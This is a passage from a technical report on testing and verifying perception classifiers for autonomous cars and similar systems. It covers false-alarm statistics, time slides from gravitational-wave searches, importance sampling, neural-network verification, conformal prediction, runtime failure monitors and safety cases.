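A change of place can do much more harm. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested their networks on recordings from Paris. After training on nuScenes, which used the same lidar model as the Paris recordings, MinkowskiNet fell from 73.5 to 32.5 and FRNet from 75.1 to 28.5. After training on SemanticKITTI, which used a different lidar, FRNet fell from 66.0 to 3.4, but MinkowskiNet only from 64.3 to 33.3. The comparison is rough, because some of the Paris recordings include rain and the two training sets differ in more than the sensor. Still, FRNet's drop to 3.4 shows why developers need separate results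 for new places and new devices.

Splitting the data this way also shows how small a test is. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms at 30 glass buildings might still raise one at up to 10% of such buildings, even if the test includes a million scans.

### Hours without a false alarm

Suppose the requirement is at most one false alarm per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, about 30,000 hours without a false alarm would support the claim that a classifier meets this requirement at 95% confidence, if false alarms occur independently. A hundred cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need 38 days. If one false alarm occurs, the total driving time needed rises to about 47,400 hours.

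The test is hard to pass even for a good system. A system that averages one false alarm every 20,000 hours is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a false alarm. To have a 90% chance, it would need to average about 285,000 hours between false alarms.

The test hours also have to represent the conditions of use. A hundred cars in one city in June would accumulate 30,000 hours without encountering a low winter sun. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after every change to the software. Developers can replay the same recordings with the new version, but if they used the earlier false alarms to improve it, the recordings are no longer an independent test.

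Overall scores are a poor substitute for these hours. At 20 scans a second, 10,000 hours contain 720 million scans, so the requirement concerns errors far too rare to affect an F1 score. Mobilia and Guidi found that deeper decision trees slightly improved F1 for the second half of the observing run but made the scores of the most signal-like noise unstable. Neither F1 nor the curve of recall against false alarms showed this instability. Mobilia and Guidi chose shallower trees because a few noise events with very high scores matter most in a search for rare signals.

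### Time slides

Gravitational-wave researchers can measure false-alarm rates far below one per observing run. They cannot shield a detector from real waves to record pure noise, so they shift the timestamps of one detector's data relative to the other's. If the shift is longer than the 10 milliseconds a wave can take to travel between the detectors, plus a margin for timing errors, the two detectors' signals from the same wave no longer coincide, and every coincidence in the shifted data is false. Researchers repeat this procedure, called a time slide, with many different shifts.

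Suppose two detectors record for T = 10 days and researchers use N = 1,000 shifts. The shifted data then amount to N × T = 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If n = 19 false coincidences are at least as strong as a certain candidate, noise produces one that strong about every 526 days. The probability that it does so at least once in the original ten days is

1 − e^(−(n + 1)/N) = 1 − e^(−20/1,000) = 2%

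The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero when nothing in the shifted data is as strong as the candidate.

To test the first detected merger, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration (2016, *GW150914*) shifted 16 days of data about ten million times, in multiples of 0.1 seconds, to produce the equivalent of 608,000 years of data. The merger was stronger than every false coincidence in it. Because the search had treated three classes of template separately, the collaborations divided by three and reported a false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years. They had settled the search's configuration on earlier data, so they could not have tuned it to favour the event. Noise would match their second-strongest candidate about once every 2.3 years, so it had a 2% chance of doing so during the 16 days. They did not claim that candidate as a detection, although they had found no glitch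 to explain it.

The 608,000 years are not as informative as they sound, because they contain the same glitches over and over in different pairings. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides in a network*, derived the typical relative error of the estimated rate:

√[(1/(rT)) × (1/N + p₁ + p₂)]

Here r is the rate of false coincidences, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each detector records a glitch in a given short interval. More shifts reduce 1/N but not p₁ or p₂. In the paper's example, two detectors with equal glitch rates run for about four months, and noise produces one coincidence every three years. With 100 shifts the error is about 30%, and beyond about 20,000 shifts it levels off at 2%. If one detector recorded only a single glitch and the other recorded two per second, the error stays near 100% however many shifts researchers use,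 because a rate estimated from one glitch is very uncertain. A kind of glitch that occurs once a month has a 59% chance of being absent from 16 days of data, and shifting the data cannot add it.

Time slides also fail when a disturbance affects both detectors at once, because shifting one detector's data separates the two signals that the disturbance caused. LIGO used to have two detectors at Hanford, and *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) explains that time slides underestimated the false coincidences between them because the detectors shared noise. *Search for gravitational waves from binary black hole inspiral, merger and ringdown* (2011) reports discarding every event that appeared at both Hanford detectors but not at Livingston.

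This is the main reason most fields have no equivalent. A single sensor has nothing to shift against. A car has several sensors, but the same sun and glass buildings can cause false alarms in more than one of them at once. In the earlier example of two sensors whose false alarms sometimes had a shared cause, the joint rate was about 1 in 20,000. If engineers shifted one sensor's data by an hour, they would separate the shared false alarms and measure a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, about 50 times too low. They would also find false coincidences by matching detections of real pedestrians who had passed an hour apart. Gravitational-wave detectors avoid most of these problems because they are thousands of kilometres apart and real signals are rare.

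### Searching for rare failures

Without time slides, developers can search for failures in a simulator. A search program starts with random scenes that contain no target, keeps those with the highest target scores from the classifier, varies them slightly and repeats the process. This may find a dangerous combination of sun angle and wet road much sooner than a grid like the one in the stop-sign study, where each further setting with three levels triples the number of scenarios. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest random sampling or a targeted search. However, the number of failures a search finds does not measure how often they occur on the road, because the search favours scenes that cause them.

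Importance sampling corrects for this. Developers choose scenes from a distribution q that contains many difficult cases, then weight each failure by how much rarer its scene is in reality. If p is the distribution of scenes in actual use, the estimated failure rate from n scenes is

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the classifier fails on scene xᵢ and 0 if it does not.

Suppose severe glare occurs on 1 drive in 10,000 and causes a false alarm on 20% of those drives, and that nothing else causes one. The true false-alarm rate is then 1 in 50,000 drives, so 1,000 ordinary simulated drives would probably contain no false alarms. If developers add glare to half of the 1,000 drives, they can expect about 100 false alarms. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would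 need more than five million simulated drives to reach that precision.

The estimate is only as accurate as p. If glare really occurs on 1 drive in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Omitting an artifact from the simulator can cause a larger error. Suppose reflections in glass occur on 1 drive in 1,000 and cause a false alarm on half of those drives. The true rate is then about 1 in 1,900 drives, 26 times the estimate. If the simulator contains no reflective glass, the developers will still calculate a rate of 1 in 50,000, with an estimated error of about 10%.

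## Verifying classifiers and arguing that they are safe

Testing covers only the inputs that developers recorded or simulated, however long it runs. Formal verification can cover every input in a specified set, even an infinite one. Developers choose the set and a property of the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property always holds. For example, the set might contain every version of a street photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%, and the property might be that the network never reports a pedestrian. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample (an input in the set for which the property fails), or it runs out of time.

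### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Suppose a network receives the strength x of a radar echo and computes

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

d = 2h₁ − h₂ − 3.5

Here d is the pedestrian score minus the background score, so the network reports a pedestrian when d is positive. The developers want to prove that it never reports one for echoes of strength 0 to 2.

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes the range of each neuron in turn. For x between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The largest d these ranges allow is 2 × 2 − 0 − 3.5 = 0.5, and the smallest is 0 − 1 − 3.5 = −4.5. Because the upper bound is positive, the method does not prove the property, even though the property is true, since d rises from −3.5 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 2.

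The bound is loose because interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent. It combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, but h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and h₂ is then 1. In a deep network, such errors accumulate across layers, and the final interval may be too wide to be useful.

A better method bounds each neuron by a linear formula in x instead of two numbers. Since h₂ is never less than x − 1,

d ≤ 2x − (x − 1) − 3.5 = x − 2.5

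which is at most −0.5 in this range and proves the property. The choice of formula matters. It is also true that h₂ is never less than 0, but this gives d ≤ 2x − 3.5, which is again 0.5 at x = 2. Modern verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of these lines to find the tightest bound.

In larger networks, even the best slopes may give bounds that are too loose. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. In the example, h₂ is zero when x is at most 1, so d = 2x − 3.5, which is at most −1.5. When x is between 1 and 2, d = x − 2.5, which is at most −0.5. The network is linear within each case, so these bounds are exact. But n neurons that can switch on or off within the set may produce 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the cases that the linear bounds fail to settle.

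### How large a network can be

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

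The table shows its results on some of the image problems and on a small aircraft collision-avoidance network.

| Network | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

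The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, whereas those for transformers, a type of network with more complicated operations, allow a small change to every pixel. The benchmarks' designers had also removed the easiest transformer and CIFAR-100 problems. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) says verification is limited to networks "of modest size". That now seems too simple, though it is still fair for demanding properties.

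Object detectors are still hard to verify. The competition's version of YOLO, a widely used detector, has a much smaller main network than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A detector that takes images of 640 by 640 pixels has about 150 times as many input pixels. α,β-CROWN settled 66 of the 72 YOLO problems, which asked whether at least one box would still report the object after a small change to the image. Proving this rules out certain misses. To rule out false alarms, the developers would have to prove that no box reports a pedestrian in an image without one.

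Training a network to be easy to verify can also make it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A car would probably be less safe if its detector lost that much accuracy to gain a proof.

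Verifiers can have faults too. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed program and one from the winner. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner, and received full marks. But almost none of those problems has a known counterexample, and the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is somewhat suspect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

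### Why small changes do not describe a glint

Most verification of image classifiers considers small, independent changes to the pixels of one image. Such changes describe random noise and some deliberate attacks well, but not sensor artifacts. Suppose a glint raises the brightness of a patch of cloud from 40 to 250 on a scale of 0 to 255. A proof that covers changes of up to 8 levels does not apply. If the developers raise the limit to 210 levels for every pixel, the proof must cover the glint but also nearly every other image, including images of real targets. Any useful classifier reports a target in some of those images, so the developers cannot prove that it never reports one.

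Ghosts cause the same difficulty because a reflected pedestrian adds a whole group of lidar points or radar detections that no small change to the existing measurements can produce. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that limits on pixel changes do not capture the simple structure of many real effects. When a camera turns, for example, a single angle determines how thousands of pixels change.

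One competition benchmark does start from camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and several verifiers settled 99 of its 100 problems. But the benchmark gives each pixel its own range of values, which again discards the relation between pixels. A car's camera also moves much further between any two frames than the benchmark allows.

### Verification over physical conditions

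A more useful set consists of all the inputs that a physical quantity can produce as it varies over a range. In the two-neuron example, suppose a typical adult at a certain distance returns an echo of strength 4, and a wall reflects a share r of the power that hits it. The signal for a third-order type-2 ghost reflects off the wall twice, so the ghost has strength 4r². For every wall that reflects up to 70%, the ghost's strength is at most 1.96, and the proof guarantees that the network will reject it. A wall that reflects 80% produces a ghost of strength 2.56, which the network reports as a pedestrian.

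The proof also applies if a child behind a guard rail returns an echo of strength 1.9, so it guarantees that the network will miss the child. Verification establishes how the network responds to an input, whatever caused that input.

For a camera, developers can place a model of the sensor in front of the classifier. The model computes an image from quantities such as the sun's angle, and the verifier computes bounds for the model and classifier together. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) did this for a simulated car with an emergency braking system. They trained a small network on simulated camera images to generate the camera's view from the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. They divided the possible starting states into cells. For each cell, they searched for a simulated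 failure and, if they found none, tried to prove that the car would always reach its goal without entering an unsafe state.

Their method resolved more than 80% of the state space with colour images, for which nobody had previously published verification results. On an easier greyscale version, it resolved the whole state space, including the 38% that an earlier verifier had left unresolved. The greyscale test used an older image generator, whose variation comes from random numbers with no direct physical meaning, so only the colour result covers a stated range of physical conditions. Resolved cells include those in which the search found a failure, so a resolved cell is not necessarily safe.

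The method allows the lighting to change arbitrarily from one image to the next, which makes the proof stricter than it needs to be. The image model is the more serious limitation. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for a real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. A proof for every sun angle therefore does not cover reflections that the model never renders, or glare brighter than it can render.

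*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes guarantees that assume bounded errors or a known distribution, and proposes checking the model of perception against data as part of the verification. Other researchers replace the classifier with a table of its measured error rates and verify only the rest of the system. This avoids the problem of scale, but the proof depends on those error rates still holding on the road.

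### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no model of the sensor and works with a network of any size. It replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The developers proceed as follows:

1. They set aside n labelled examples that they did not use in training.
2. For each example, they compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
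3. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. They call this score q.
4. For each new input, the system returns every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 examples and an α of 5%, q is the 950th score. If q is 0.8, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A candidate with probabilities of 0.95 for pedestrian and 0.05 for background gets only the pedestrian label, while one with 0.7 and 0.3 gets both labels, so the system can treat the second candidate as doubtful.

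The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the 999, meaning that shuffling all 1,000 would not change their joint probability. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, since a poor classifier produces more sets with several labels.

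Exchangeability often fails in practice. If the calibration data come from summer and the car drives in winter, the new scores may be higher than the calibration scores. Successive scans of one glass building are not exchangeable with scans of the next, and data from a new type of missile are not exchangeable with data from older types. In each case, the share of correct sets can fall well below 95% without the procedure detecting the drop.

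The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so at the published missile-warning ratio, a system that labels every track "false" easily meets a 95% target even though it misses every missile.

Developers can fix this by calibrating each class separately, but they then need enough examples of the rare class. With n real events, the smallest error rate they can choose is 1/(n + 1). Below that, the system has to include "missile" in every set, so it can't discard anything. If the Space Force study contained 83 real events, as its published ratio would imply, the lowest rate they could choose would be 1/84, or 1.2%. To promise a miss rate of 0.1%, developers would need 999 real events, which would take about 15 years to collect at 65 a year.

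This 1.2% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, which is why it is lower than the 3.6% that the rule of three gives for the same 83 events. The rule of three gives a limit that they can claim with 95% confidence for the filter they built, which is usually what a safety engineer wants to know.

Even calibrating each class separately does not prevent errors on a rare kind of input within a class. If reflections in glass are 1% of all non-targets, the system can be wrong about every one of them and still be right about 99% of non-targets. Conformal prediction is useful for controlling the overall rate of doubtful cases, but it is weak evidence about rare artifacts unless developers collect examples of them and calibrate on those separately. Some verifiers also offer conformal prediction for networks too large for their other methods, though Ladner and colleagues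 note that the guarantee is then only probabilistic.

### Monitors that predict failures

A runtime monitor flags unreliable outputs while a classifier is operating. An OOD score can serve as a monitor, but developers can also train one directly on the classifier's mistakes.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when the object detector YOLOv8 has missed people in a photograph. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a network that learned general visual features without labels. It converts each network's features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training made the angle small for photographs in which the detector had found everyone and large for those in which it had missed someone. Two unrelated lists of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles,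 so the monitor should also give a warning when neither network extracts meaningful features from an input.

The researchers set the threshold at a false-positive rate of 5% and tested the monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. With OOD scores as monitors, it found about 65%. The OOD scores had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54 for telling safe photographs from unsafe ones, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor. The comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on labelled failures, while the OOD scores used only photographs without failures. With a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, using DINO's features alone, the detector found 69.1%.

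The monitor only rejects photographs and leaves the detections unchanged, so the 84.5% does not mean that the system found more people. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many photographs it rejected, but their figures imply a minimum share of people in them. The detector found about 6,930 people in total, so it found at most that many in the accepted photographs. The people it found there were 84.5% of those present, so the accepted photographs contain at most about 8,200 people (6,930/0.845). The rejected photographs therefore contain at least 24% of all the people. A car would need a safe response to every rejected photograph, and slowing down so often might not be practical.

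The monitor was less effective on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, it raised recall among accepted images from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, it raised average recall from 29.1% to 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for a nearest-neighbour OOD score. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts these results. The lower figures are realistic because the threshold came from ordinary photographs, as it would for a real system entering new conditions.

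This monitor predicts misses, and nobody has shown that the same design would predict false alarms from artifacts. It might not, because DINO processes the same photograph as the detector, and both may well mistake a clear reflection of a person for a real one. A monitor that uses a different sensor would be more independent. Running a second large network also takes time, which the researchers did not measure.

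An evaluation of a monitor should therefore report at least the share of failures the monitor catches, the share of all inputs it rejects, the delay it adds, and how often it fails on the same inputs as the classifier.

### Safety cases

Proofs, tests and monitors each support a limited claim. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how to build one for a system that uses machine learning. In their process, developers identify the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, and derive safety requirements for that component. They keep the verification data away from the people who train the model, and independent testers check whether the model meets the requirements.

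Every claim in the argument applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions the developers designed the system for, such as motorways in daylight. OOD detection can support the safety case during development by revealing conditions in the domain that the training data barely cover. In operation, it can indicate that the system has left the domain, so that the car can slow down or hand over control. The safety case must also specify what happens after a warning and who decides whether the original argument still holds.

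OOD detection suits covariate shifts better than changes in the probability of a label for a given input. Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in how often different inputs occur while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Darkness, a loose sensor mounting, or a program that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit can cause one. An artifact can instead change the probability of the label for an input that looks familiar. In the earlier missile example, adding artifacts made a certain signal much less likely to come from a missile, but the signal itself stayed the same, so its OOD score would raise no warning. To detect such a change, the operators would have to keep checking how many alarms in a sample were real.

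### What standards and regulators expect

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Phantom braking for a radar ghost is a typical example, because the radar and the software may both be working as designed. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk from known ones, and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard leaves them to set and justify their own target for the rate of false braking.

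ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component and its datasets, test against them, present an assurance argument, and continue to monitor the component after release. They should therefore be able to explain which kinds of sensor artifact the training data contain and why those are enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

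The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. Applicants should define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay within it. They should also estimate how well the model will perform on new data and show that its output stays stable under small changes and adverse conditions. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on a proposal to turn its work on trustworthy AI into formal regulatory material.

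Formal verification can provide part of this evidence for small networks. Collins Aerospace contributed to the verification competition three networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, each with at most 262,000 parameters. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems and found counterexamples in 17 of them. But these networks receive measurements from a machine whose normal behaviour engineers know well, while images from a camera pointed at a street are much less predictable.

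### A safety argument for a radar ghost

Suppose developers want to show that a car will brake hard for a radar ghost no more than once in 10,000 hours of driving. They plan to brake only if a camera confirms the radar's detection, and they make these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A ghost pedestrian appears in the car's path at most once in 10 hours | Recordings from the intended roads, with reflecting surfaces located by lidar |
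| The radar classifier and a geometric check reject at least 90% of these ghosts | Tests at walls that the developers kept out of the training data |
| **Weakest link:** the camera wrongly confirms at most 1% of the remaining ghosts | Camera images recorded when a ghost had passed the radar checks |
| All the checks together reject at most 1 in 1,000 real pedestrians | Recordings of real people near walls, glass and guard rails |
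| The car recognises when it has left the conditions that the tests covered | Tests of the monitor in fog, low sun and unfamiliar places |

If the first three claims are true, the rate of false braking is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 an hour, which just meets the target. The fourth claim is necessary because a car that never brakes would satisfy the other three.

The camera claim is the weakest because the developers will be tempted to support it with the camera's ordinary false-alarm rate. A plastered wall produces a radar ghost but no visible reflection, so the camera may be wrong less than 1% of the time there. A glass shopfront, however, can also produce a visible reflection of the pedestrian in the same place as the radar ghost. If only 5% of the ghosts that pass the radar checks come from such glass, and the camera confirms all of those, the share it confirms rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01,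 or about 6%. The car would then brake for a ghost about once in 1,700 hours, six times the allowed rate.

To support the 1% directly, the developers would need to record about 300 ghosts that pass the radar checks, with the camera falsely confirming none of them. At one such ghost per 100 hours, this would take 30,000 hours of driving, the same as testing the complete system against the 10,000-hour target. Dividing the argument into separate claims therefore reduces the driving needed only if the developers assume that the camera and radar fail independently, or if they deliberately seek out reflecting buildings. If they seek out buildings, they need many different ones and need to know how common glass fronts are on the roads where the car will drive.
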